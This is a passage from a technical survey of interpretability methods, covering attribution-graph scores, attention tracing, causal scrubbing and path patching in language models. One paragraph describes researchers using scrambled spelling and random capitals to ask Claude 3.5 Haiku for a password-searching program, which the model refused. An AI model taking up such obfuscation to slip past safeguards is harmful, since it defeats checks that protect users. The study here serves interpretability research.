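An unpruned graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it before reading it. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the output and keep those that together account for about 80% of it. They then keep the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They chose both thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary.

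Pruned nodes then count as errors, so the scores reflect the loss from pruning. The figures below are for graphs of a single prompt, in which the model completes the acronym of an invented security group.

| Influence kept | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

The size of the error term depends on how pruned nodes are counted. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025) adds each pruned node's output to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values. If two pruned features merged into the same error node contribute +3 and −3 to the same target, they cancel and add nothing to the error, whereas counting them separately would add 6.

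The diagrams in published case studies are smaller still, because researchers draw only the nodes they find interesting and merge similar features into groups. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams because they leave out parts that are dull but necessary, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate attribution graphs, does score such diagrams. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that Neuronpedia counts a feature as explained only if the researcher has put it into a group. A completeness score can therefore refer to the full graph, the pruned graph or the diagram, and the three scores will differ widely for the same prompt.

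### Why a high score doesn't limit the damage

The replacement score discards the signs of the edges, so a score of 0.61 does not mean that the errors could change the output by at most 39%. Suppose a logit receives +50 from one feature, −50 from another and +4 from an error node. The absolute values sum to 104, so the error's share is under 4%, but the two features cancel and the whole net input comes from the error. Conversely, two error nodes that contribute +20 and −20 lower the score considerably, although removing both would leave the logit unchanged.

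The scores also apply to a model in which every error vector is still present. Removing an error vector would change the inputs to later features, switch some of those features on or off, and alter the attention patterns, but the graph holds all of these fixed.

Influence is still a reasonable guide to which features matter. Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature on 20 prompts and measured how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between these effects and the graph's influence values was 0.72. They also found that the local replacement model's response to a perturbation differs more from the original model's with each layer.

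Training a transcoder to produce better output can lower its replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a set of per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 so that the replacement model's predictions would match the original's more closely. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20 and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) hardly moved, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. They stopped there because they were measuring progress by that score, but someone who wanted the replacement model to behave like the original would have preferred the fine-tuned version.

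Reconstruction error can't replace the scores either. Lindsey and colleagues also tried transcoders with a skip connection, a linear map from the MLP's input to its output. These reconstruct the output better, but in GPT-2 their replacement scores were no higher. The skip connection passes on everything in its input, including errors from earlier layers. All of this counts toward reconstruction, but only the part that came from features counts toward the replacement score. In the experiments of Zhuo and colleagues, the transcoder with the worst reconstruction, an FVU of 32%, had the second-best replacement score of four. Their explanation is that it had 452 active features per token, against 360 or fewer for the others, which gave the graph more paths that avoid error nodes.

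Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs from the MLPs' own neurons and note that keeping every neuron gives a perfect replacement score of 1.0. Such a graph has no error because it simplifies nothing, but no one could read it. A replacement score therefore means little without the number of active units.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) scored graphs for 300 conversations and found that both scores rose as conversations grew from two turns to six. This may be because longer conversations spread the computation over more features, but the paper did not test any explanation.

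An average over ordinary prompts can also hide complete failures. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling and random capitals to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for a program that searches for passwords, and the model refused. The graph contained features related to refusal at the point where the answer began, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had been trained on ordinary text, which this prompt did not resemble. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often look strange in this way, so good scores on ordinary text are weak evidence that the method will work on them. Lindsey and colleagues report that many graphs have too many error nodes for researchers to trace the circuits that matter.

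Error nodes do at least make a gap visible. The remaining omissions never reach an error node, and neither score registers them.

### Frozen attention

As in the Aunt Sally example, frozen attention hides how a model answers multiple-choice questions. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. According to the graph, the model answers "B" mainly because the letter B appears in the prompt. The model chose that letter over A and C by attending to it, but the graph doesn't show how it made that choice. A graph like this could have a replacement score of 1 and still leave out the step that researchers want to understand.

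Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. Before a head's attention scores become a pattern, each one is a product of the residual streams at two positions: the query position $q$, which receives information, and the key position $k$, which supplies it:

$$s = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k.$$

If each stream is written as a sum of SAE features, a constant and an error term, multiplying out the score $s$ gives a sum over pairs of terms, one from each position. A researcher can then read off which pairs made the head attend where it did. Five of the nine kinds of pair still include at least one error term.

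In the multiple-choice question, a small group of heads responded to features that mark an answer as correct. To test this, the researchers suppressed these features on "1945" and added them to another option, and they report that the results supported the mechanism. For Aunt Sally, the relevant heads responded to features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from those heads' input at "Sally", the model guessed generic aunt names instead.

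This approach explains a head's attention scores but not how those scores together determine where the head attends. A head divides its attention among all positions, so it may attend to one word mainly because the others scored even lower. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position but have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered.

Adding attention to the graphs made them explain the MLPs less well. The number of possible routes through attention heads between two distant transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the researchers needed features at every layer to divide the routes into single steps. They tried two ways of replacing or decomposing the attention layers, but in both, errors accumulated in the residual stream until error nodes dominated the graph. They settled on SAEs that encode the original residual stream afresh at each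 layer, which prevents the build-up. But without transcoders, an edge through an MLP is only a gradient, accurate for small changes around one prompt.

Other groups have kept the transcoders and developed sparse units for attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined the two in a two-layer model and recovered the circuit for induction, the kind of copying in the Aunt Sally example. The model was too small to do much else of interest. Neuronpedia now generates graphs of this type for Qwen3-1.7B, using attention units from the research group OpenMOSS. It also lists the pairs of features that explain where each unit attends.

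A third option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attended to fewer positions. Accounting for 90% of the attention behind an edge then required 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. But the simpler graph describes the retrained model, and the original GPT-2 may work differently.

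### Features that switch on or off

Inactive features have no edges and no effect on the scores, even when their inactivity explains the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. When the model is asked about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so the graph omits them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented Michael Batkin. Finding such features without a well-chosen second prompt would require searching through millions of inactive ones.

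Inactive features matter even more when someone uses a graph to predict the effect of an intervention. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied this with TopK SAEs, which give every feature a score, keep the $k$ highest and set the rest to zero. The SAEs for Pythia-70M, for example, keep 16 of 32,768 features. Suppose an SAE keeps two features, the top three scores are 5, 3 and 2.9, and an intervention at the previous layer lowers the second score by 0.2. An attribution graph predicts that the second feature's activation will fall from 3 to 2.8. But the third feature now has a higher score, so the second feature's activation falls to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9.

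Li found that setting one feature to zero changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases, across five public pairs of SAEs. The features that entered or left the selection accounted for at least about three quarters of the squared change in activations. For one pair in Pythia-70M, the median error of the usual graph was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change gives an error of 1. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to the score of every feature, active or not, and selects the top $k$ again. Its median error was 0.121.

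However, the margin graph was worse at predicting the model's output. Li wrote the predicted activations back into Pythia-70M and measured its preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one. Across 4,893 interventions, the average error in the predicted change in this preference was 0.285 logits for the margin graph and 0.146 for the usual graph. Assuming no change gave an error of 0.237, so the margin graph did worse than this baseline even though it described the features more accurately than the usual graph.

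The error term explains this. When one feature replaces another in the selection, the SAE's reconstruction jumps, even if the activation has barely moved. The error term jumps in the opposite direction and cancels the excess. Li's test kept the error term at its old value, so nothing cancelled the jump. Attribution graphs also hold it fixed, by giving error nodes no inputs. In the real model, an intervention that changes the features also changes the error, so predicting only one of these changes can be less accurate than predicting neither.

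The size of the effect depends on the type of SAE. With ReLU SAEs, whose feature activations rise smoothly from zero, the usual graph's median error was only 0.075. The cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues could have similar jumps, because their features switch on abruptly at a threshold. But Li's experiments cover only SAEs in small models, and the output test covers a single task.

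### The right output by another route

A transcoder can also reproduce every MLP output perfectly and still compute it differently from the model. There is then no error at all. One group of researchers demonstrated this in a network with weights they had set by hand. It takes four inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each +1 or −1, and determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Four neurons in the first layer compare the pairs:

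$$\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A single neuron in the second layer adds up the four results and subtracts 1, which leaves a positive number only if both pairs differ. The answer takes two steps, and the second depends on the first.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. An attribution graph made from this transcoder would score 1 for completeness and replacement, and it would show the answer coming from the inputs in one step. But in the real network, cutting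 the link between the two layers destroys the answer. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same data captured the second step, because their first-layer features can't write to the second layer's output.

Cross-layer training encourages such shortcuts. The sparsity penalty used by Ameisen and colleagues depends on the length of the vector formed by joining a feature's output vectors end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length 2, so the penalty is lower than for four separate features that each write a vector of length 1. Once an early feature is active, making it write to later layers too adds less to the penalty than activating separate features there.

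Two things limit how far the example generalises. A table for 16 inputs is easy to learn, but one covering most of what a language model does would be impossibly large. The shortcut would also probably fail on inputs other than +1 and −1, so a researcher could detect it by testing the transcoder outside its training data. The evidence from language models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, the researchers' cross-layer transcoder used more than three times as many features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas per-layer transcoders spread theirs evenly. Zhuo and colleagues saw a similar skew toward early layers in Qwen3-8B-Base, with about 14 active features per token in the third layer, which is easy to reconstruct, and fewer than one in the last. However, features that really do persist through many layers would produce the same pattern.

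The choice of transcoder can change the conclusion of a case study. In the MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 2B has memorised, a list of verbs ends with "sell". With per-layer transcoders, the graph shows general features for lists of present-tense verbs helping to produce that word. With a cross-layer transcoder, these features are missing, and the model seems to look the word up directly. Suppressing the general features shifted the model's prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. These results favour the per-layer account, although nobody knows the true circuit.

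Ameisen and colleagues describe a milder case of their own. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, the per-layer graph contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, and features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph collapses the chain into features at the first layer. The graph becomes much easier to read, but if the reinforcement also happens in the model, the graph omits it. Collapsing chains also shortens paths, and shorter paths account for most of the cross-layer transcoder's lead in replacement score. Some of that lead may therefore come from skipping steps that the model takes.

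## What does causal scrubbing do with the parts an explanation calls irrelevant?

In causal scrubbing, the researcher states which parts of the network matter and what they represent, scrambles everything else, and measures how much worse the network performs. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 report from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, introduced the method. It is nearly the reverse of an attribution graph, which holds much of the network fixed while tracing influence.

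### From a hypothesis to a set of swaps

A hypothesis has three parts. The first is a graph of the network's real computation, usually including the loss. The second is a smaller graph, called the interpretation, whose nodes compute simple features of the input. The third is a map that pairs each node of the interpretation with a node of the network. The map implies that two inputs with the same feature value are interchangeable at the paired network node, but it doesn't specify how the activation there encodes the feature.

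Suppose a network receives three numbers and must compute whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher proposes that node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, node D combines the results, and node C is irrelevant. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so swapping A's activations between these inputs shouldn't affect the answer. C's activation can come from any input.

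Causal scrubbing makes all such swaps at once:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset and keep its label for scoring the output.
2. Start at the output node. For each parent that appears in the interpretation, draw a new input that has the same value of that parent's feature as the reference input.
3. Use the new input as the reference for that parent, and repeat step 2 for the parent's own parents until the recursion reaches the input.
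4. For every other parent of a node, use its activation on a random input.
5. Run the network's real computation at each node on this mixture of activations, and score the final output.

This amounts to unrolling the network into a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. To test one hypothesis about a network that checks brackets, Redwood Research combined up to 51 inputs in a single run. The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many runs, and it should match the original loss if the hypothesis is right.

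### Why resample?

Redwood Research chose resampling because researchers who call a component irrelevant usually mean that its activation carries no information the behaviour needs. This is a weaker claim than saying the network could work without the component. Replacing the activation with one from a random input keeps the values in the component's usual range and removes only their link to the right answer.

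Mean ablation can make a component look useful or harmful even when it carries no information. Suppose a network predicts a number, and fixing such a component at its average raises every prediction. The ablation then increases the error on data where the network tends to guess too high and reduces it on data where the network tends to guess too low.

Zero ablation can also hide a real dependence. Networks trained with dropout, which zeroes random components during training, may learn to use a backup when a component outputs zero. Zeroing the component then triggers the backup, and performance barely falls. A resampled activation doesn't trigger the backup, so the network uses the wrong information and performs worse.

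When several parts are irrelevant, their activations can come from one random input or from several. Redwood Research samples a new random input for each node and uses it for all of that node's irrelevant parents. If every component had its own random input instead, the result would depend on whether the researcher treated an attention layer as one node or as eight.

Sampling the supposedly irrelevant parts' activations from the same input tests whether their joint output carries relevant information. Sampling each part's activations from a separate input also tests whether the relations between the parts matter. For example, if one part always cancels another, separate sampling destroys the cancellation that joint sampling would preserve.

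Separate draws can be an easier test than a shared draw, even though they permit more combinations. Suppose two irrelevant parts each add the same random error to the output, with a variance of 1. The combined error has a variance of 4. Separate draws make the two errors independent, which lowers the combined variance to 2, so the scrubbed network is less noisy than the real one.

### Resampling an error term

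Explanations often predict an activation only approximately. The researcher can then rewrite the activation $a(x)$ as a prediction $\phi(x)$ plus an error, and call the error irrelevant. Scrubbing keeps the prediction for the current input $x$ and takes the error from another input $x'$:

$$a_{\text{scrubbed}} = \phi(x) + [a(x') - \phi(x')].$$

If the prediction is 4 and the true activation is 5, the error is +1. If the error on the other input is −2, replacing +1 with −2 gives a scrubbed activation of 4 − 2 = 2.

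For an SAE, the prediction is the reconstruction, so the scrubbed activation is $\hat{h}(x) + e(x')$. The resampled error has the usual size and kind, but it comes from a different input. The resulting vector may still differ from the activations that later layers normally receive, since no single input produces that combination.

Resampling the error leaves the loss unchanged only if later layers neither use the error nor correct it. In a simple case, one neuron stores two features that interfere with each other. Resampling the interference moves the mistakes to different inputs but leaves the average loss about the same. If a later layer receives the same interference by another route and subtracts it, resampling makes it subtract the wrong amount. The loss then rises, so the explanation has to include the correction. The loss also rises if the resampled error contains useful features,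 as would presumably happen with the SAE errors that helped Pythia-70M choose the right verb.

### How much does the explanation discard?

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the same work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe the scrubbed inputs mathematically. These inputs are as random as possible, provided that the values entering each node of the interpretation have the same joint distribution as on real data. Entropy measures this randomness in bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit.

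The entropy of the scrubbed inputs, $H$, divides exactly among the nodes of the interpretation:

$$H(\text{scrubbed inputs}) = H(\text{output}) + \sum_n \big[H(\text{inputs to } n) - H(\text{output of } n)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the information that node $n$ discards. The identity holds because scrubbing works backwards through the tree, drawing each node's inputs given its output and independently of everything else in the tree. Each draw adds exactly the information the node had discarded. A part the researcher calls irrelevant counts as a node that discards everything it receives.

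Take an interpretation with four fair bits, in which one AND combines the first two, another AND combines the last two, and an OR combines the results. The output is 1 with probability 7/16, so its entropy is 0.989 bits. Each AND receives 2 bits and outputs 1 with probability 1/4, an entropy of 0.811 bits, so it discards 1.189. The OR receives 1.623 bits and discards 0.634. The total is

$$0.989 + 0.634 + 2 \times 1.189 \approx 4 \text{ bits}.$$

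Only the 0.989 bits in the output tie a scrubbed run to its reference input. Scrubbing redraws the other 3.011.

The scrubbed inputs can have more total entropy than the real data. If the second and third bits are always equal, the data have 3 bits of entropy. But causal scrubbing draws the inputs to the two ANDs separately, so the second and third bits no longer always match, and the scrubbed inputs have about 3.93 bits. The extra 0.93 bits come from combinations that never occur in the data.

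None of these figures depends on the network. In the original example, a researcher who wrongly paired the first bit with the third and the second with the fourth would still get 4 bits. The figures measure how much can be scrambled according to the explanation, and only the change in loss tests whether the explanation is right. An interpretation that copies every value unchanged discards nothing and permits no swaps, so it passes for any network and is as uninformative as an attribution graph that keeps every neuron.

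### Matching brackets

Redwood Research tried causal scrubbing on a three-layer transformer that classifies sequences of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Earlier analysis had suggested that the network makes two checks. The count check requires that the sequence start with an opening bracket and have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting check requires that opening brackets never outnumber closing ones when counted from the right. Two attention heads seemed to carry the result of the count check, and a third seemed to carry the result of the nesting check.

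The network's loss is 0.0003 nats. Shuffling the labels raises it to 4.30, the baseline for the recovered fractions below.

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads report the checks, ignoring which bracket comes first | 0.52 | 88% |
| Same, but the count heads also check the first bracket | 0.30 | 93% |
| Second row, plus how the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
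| Second row, plus how the nesting head uses each position | 0.68 | 84% |
| Second row, plus both additions | 1.22 | 72% |

For the third row, the researchers predicted an early head's output from the proportion of opening brackets, treated the difference from the real output as irrelevant, and resampled it. Without this step, the same hypothesis had a loss of 0.55, so resampling the error did not measurably increase the loss.

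The researchers observe that the losses in the third and fourth rows add up to roughly the loss in the last. However, both already include the 0.30 from the second row. Relative to the second row, the two additions increase the loss by 0.23 and 0.38 separately but by 0.92 together, so the interaction term is 0.31, about a third of the combined increase.

A recovered fraction of 72% also sounds better than it is. About 26% of the sequences are balanced, and always predicting that probability gives a loss of 0.573, less than half the scrubbed loss. Measured against that baseline, the recovered fraction would be −113%. The researchers argue that scrubbing leaves the network very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss, and they expect that rescaling its confidence would give it a lower loss than the constant prediction. The scrubbed network does classify 82% of sequences correctly,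 compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

This study also shows that drawing parts separately can make a test too easy. In an early version of the nesting hypothesis, the researchers drew the nesting head's whole input vector at each position from one sequence, and recovered 77%. Splitting each vector into two parts from different sequences raised the figure to 81%, and using four parts raised it to 84%. The scores rose because mixing the parts diluted signs that a sequence was unbalanced, even though the more detailed claims should have been harder to satisfy. The researchers rejected the higher scores because the same hypotheses also permit drawing the parts together, which brings the figure back to 77%.

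### Induction heads

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a two-layer, attention-only language model with eight heads per layer. Two second-layer heads perform induction, which means that after "A B … A", they help predict B. On text chosen so that induction is often useful, the model's loss is 0.160. Replacing these two heads' outputs with their outputs on an unrelated text raises the loss to 0.213. The recovered fractions are fractions of this 0.053 increase.

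In the standard account, a head at the second A attends to positions that follow an earlier A. The search term (the query) comes from the current token, and the label it matches (the key) comes from a first-layer head that copies each previous token forward. The content the head copies (the value) comes from the token B. The researchers scrubbed everything else that fed each of these three inputs, first separately and then together. The last column shows what the combined result would be if the three separate losses added up.

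| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three | If losses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 20% |
| Plus the average effect of first-layer attention to the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 59% |
| Plus the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 75% |
| Plus four first-layer heads left unscrubbed for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
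| Third row, with three of those heads simplified for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 85% |

The standard account recovers only about a third of the heads' contribution. The fourth row scores highest partly because it leaves more of the network unchanged, and the researchers were dissatisfied with it because it is less specific. For the last row, they replaced three heads with versions that attend only to the current token and resampled the difference between the real and simplified outputs. The query score was 97% with this step and 87% without it, so the resampled difference contained little that the queries depended on.

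In the standard account, the separate losses of 49, 21 and 10 points add up to 80, but the combined loss is 65. Some of the damage overlaps, perhaps because a correct key helps a head less when its query is wrong. The overlap almost disappears as the hypotheses improve. In the bracket network, the combined damage was larger than the sum, so testing parts one at a time can overstate or understate what an explanation misses.

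### False hypotheses that pass

*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* tests the method on small computations whose workings are known. One of them adds four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers tested all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. The method worked in this case, as the scrubbed loss was zero for the true order and rose with the number of wrong steps in the hypothesis.

Causal scrubbing can fail to reject a false hypothesis when errors cancel in the average. Suppose a computation is meant to add up a list of numbers, but its answer is always 2 too high. The last number is either +1 or −1. The hypothesis that this number is irrelevant is false, since changing it changes the answer. But after scrubbing, the error is 0 in a quarter of cases, 4 in another quarter and 2 in the rest, so the average is still 2 and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. The researchers recommend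 checking the loss on individual examples, where the change is obvious. They expect such failures to be more common when the network itself performs poorly, because scrubbing then has room to improve some answers.

A false hypothesis can even improve the score. Redwood Research's example is a game in which a model has to guess a bit that it can't compute:

| Round | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
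|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and answer "I don't know" in hard ones, which averages 0.25 points if easy and hard rounds are equally common. Suppose a researcher claims that the model gives its guess in easy rounds and the correct answer in hard ones. For a hard round, scrubbing then draws an easy round half the time, chosen so that the model's guess there matches the hard round's correct answer. The average score in hard rounds rises from 0 to 5. In easy rounds it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because half the guesses become "I don't know". The overall average is 2.625, more than ten times the real model's 0.25.

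Less contrived networks could have the same problem. Suppose a circuit suppresses a rule of thumb in cases where the rule often fails. On data where the rule works, the suppression only hurts performance. An explanation that leaves out the suppression can then overestimate how much the rule contributes, which can hide the fact that the explanation also omits a useful component.

Other false explanations pass because the available swaps can't expose them. If two features always occur together in the dataset, scrubbing can't distinguish a component that detects one from a component that detects the other. The explanation in the first row of the bracket table ignored the opening bracket and still scored 88%. Sometimes there is nothing to swap in, because few texts have one particular first name at three exact positions and one particular surname at three others. For continuous features, the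 method requires exactly equal values, although researchers accept explanations that preserve the loss only approximately. Redwood Research has experimented with a version that gives each swap a probability, which would allow nearly equal values.

A hypothesis can also be right about an output but vague about how the network produces it. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* describes a network that compares $1/x_0$ with $1/x_1$. For positive numbers, a one-node hypothesis that it compares $x_0$ with $x_1$ passes perfectly. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, replied that this depends on how detailed the hypothesis is. If a hypothesis lists the steps of a sorting algorithm, scrubbing can reject it when the network uses a different algorithm.

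Shlegeris also suggested treating the scrubbed loss as a strong prediction of the hypothesis, instead of a complete test. A failed prediction counts against the hypothesis, but a successful one doesn't prove it. A stricter test would use whichever permitted swaps make the hypothesis look worst, or let an adversary add details to it until the score changes. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* also says that looking at the worst case would avoid its cancellation examples, though it would give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is. There is no general method for combining the researcher's and adversary's hypotheses if they rewrite the network's computation in incompatible ways.

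Comparing the whole output distribution, for instance with KL divergence, would also expose many cancellations. Shlegeris objects that this would penalise an explanation for not reproducing random interference, even when the interference doesn't help explain why the network performs well. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to explain an average loss, but finding rare failures requires looking at the individual changes.

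### How it compares with causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats causal scrubbing as part of a general theory of when a simple model is a faithful simplification of a network. Its standard test is the interchange intervention, in which the researcher swaps an activation in the network, makes the corresponding change in the simple model, and checks whether their outputs still match.

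Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that leave the simple model's values unchanged, so an interpretation that copies everything always passes. Interchange interventions can reject such an interpretation because they check whether the network changes as predicted when those values change. Scrubbing is stricter in another way, because it unrolls the network. The same component can then receive different inputs on different paths, which produces mixtures that an ordinary intervention can't. So each test accepts some explanations that the other rejects.

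In the worst case, the running time of unrolling grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation, because the algorithm visits a node once for every path to it. If every node had three important parents, ten layers would give about 59,000 paths. The induction study kept the running time manageable by using the same unrelated text for all the scrubbed parts of a run.

Both tests also measure error at the final output, by which point a small early error can have grown large. A third kind of test checks each step separately, by learning a translation from activations to the simple model's values and seeing whether the next step agrees. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers and the explanation uses the same equations with 32-bit numbers. Each step is almost right, but the system is chaotic, so the two simulations eventually diverge. This explanation would score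 well on the stepwise test but fail the output tests.

### What became of the method

Shlegeris later wrote that the poor scores were one reason Redwood Research gave up interpretability research. He didn't know how to judge a score such as 50%, because the explanation could be mostly right or useless. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a realistic model, and recommended judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task. Few researchers had built on causal scrubbing, partly, he thought, because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that the method had worked fairly well on very small models, including one that does modular arithmetic, where the existing explanation held up.

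The method's later influence is easier to see in the choice of ablation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits it with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation. Barez and colleagues still list causal scrubbing among the popular ways to validate a circuit, alongside interchange interventions. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes how it would apply to networks used in biostatistics.

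Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses the uncertainty in such scores. Any score from random swaps is an average over a sample, so it needs a stated distribution of inputs and swaps, and a margin of error. For a score between 0 and 1 and $n$ independent runs fixed in advance, a 95% margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}.$$

The bracket experiments used 2,000 runs each, so the 82% accuracy of the full hypothesis has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Researchers who check results as they come in and stop when the results look good need a wider margin. The formula for this margin doesn't apply to the recovered fractions in the bracket table, because log loss has no upper limit.

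## What happens to the paths and components that a circuit leaves out?

A researcher who proposes a circuit claims that certain parts of the network produce a behaviour and that the rest don't matter to it. This claim is simpler than a causal scrubbing hypothesis because it needn't specify what any part represents. To test it, the researcher feeds the omitted parts the wrong information and checks whether the output changes.

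### Path patching

Ablating a whole attention head disturbs connections both inside and outside the circuit, because every later layer can read the head's output from the residual stream. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching, which changes only what travels along a chosen path. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths from input to output.

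Take a network with two heads, $A$ and $B$, each of which adds its output to the stream. The input reaches the output along four paths: directly, through $A$, through $B$, and through $A$ and then $B$. Giving each path its own copy of the input turns the network into

$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_0 + A(x_1) + B\big(x_2 + A(x_3)\big).$$

With four identical copies, this is the ordinary network. To test the claim that $B$ doesn't use $A$'s output, the researcher changes only $x_3$.

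Suppose the input is a single number. Head $A$ adds twice what it reads, and head $B$ subtracts 4 from what it reads and adds the result if it is positive. On the original input, 3, $A$ adds 6, so $B$ reads 9 and adds 5, and the output is 14. Now let $x_3$ be 1, taken from another input. $B$ reads $3 + 2 = 5$ and adds 1. The direct path still supplies 3 and $A$'s own path still supplies 6, so the output is $3 + 6 + 1 = 10$. The patch lowers the output by 4, so $B$ uses $A$'s output. Replacing $A$'s output everywhere would have lowered the output by 8, but that figure alone wouldn't show how much of the effect passed through $B$.

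Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the average size of this change, over many pairs of inputs, the average unexplained effect. They divide it by the change from switching every path to the other input:

$$\text{Proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average unexplained effect}}{\text{average total effect}}.$$

In the example, patching every path lowers the output from 14 to 3, so the proportion explained for this pair is $1 - 4/11$, or 64%. The effects of separate paths needn't add up to the total effect. Patching the four paths one at a time lowers the output by 2, 4, 2 and 4, a sum of 12, but patching them all together lowers it by 11, because $B$'s contribution can't fall below zero.

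Each attention layer or MLP that adds to the residual stream doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that most early circuit work used, has 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, which gives about 17 million paths even without counting each head separately. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reduce the computation by using the same second input for every omitted path, which lets them reuse intermediate results. Wang and colleagues studied one connection at a time. They patched a sending head, froze all the other heads at their original values, recorded the resulting input to the receiving head, and inserted that input into a final run.

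When path patching shows that a circuit is incomplete, it can also help locate the missing part. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction in a two-layer model, comparing the loss token by token so that improvements on some tokens couldn't cancel out declines on others. The account explained only 28% of the induction heads' effect. Adding more paths from recent tokens raised this to 55%. They then looked at individual words on which the patched model differed from the original. In one text, "Newport Folk" appears first and "Newport Jazz" later. The original model predicted "Folk" again after the second "Newport", so the patched model, which was worse at induction, did better on "Jazz". But it did worse on repeated names, such as "Newport". One of the heads apparently also raised the probability of any distinctive word that had already appeared, regardless of the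 preceding word. Including the paths for this behaviour raised the proportion explained to 73.5%.

### Keeping only the top scorers

Finding a circuit usually involves truncation, in which researchers score every component or connection, keep those with the highest scores and ablate the others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", where the model should continue with a somewhat larger number. They patched each of the 144 heads in turn with its activation for a different number, and ranked the heads by the resulting KL divergence. Keeping the top two heads and patching the other 142 together recovered 72.8% of the effect, and keeping eight recovered 98.0%. They left all the MLPs intact.

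Truncation worked well here, but the ranking did not guarantee that it would. Each score measures the effect of patching one head while the other 143 work normally. The truncated model patches 136 of the 144 heads at once, and the resulting damage includes an interaction term that the individual scores don't capture.

### The indirect-object circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for indirect-object identification made this problem clear. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". On sentences like this, it gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference is 3.56.

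Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching. At the last word, "name mover" heads attend to a name and copy it to the output. Earlier heads make them attend less to "John", using information from still earlier heads that detect that "John" has occurred twice. The full circuit has 26 heads, each at particular token positions, and includes 1.1% of the model's combinations of head and position. Some of the 26 lower the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

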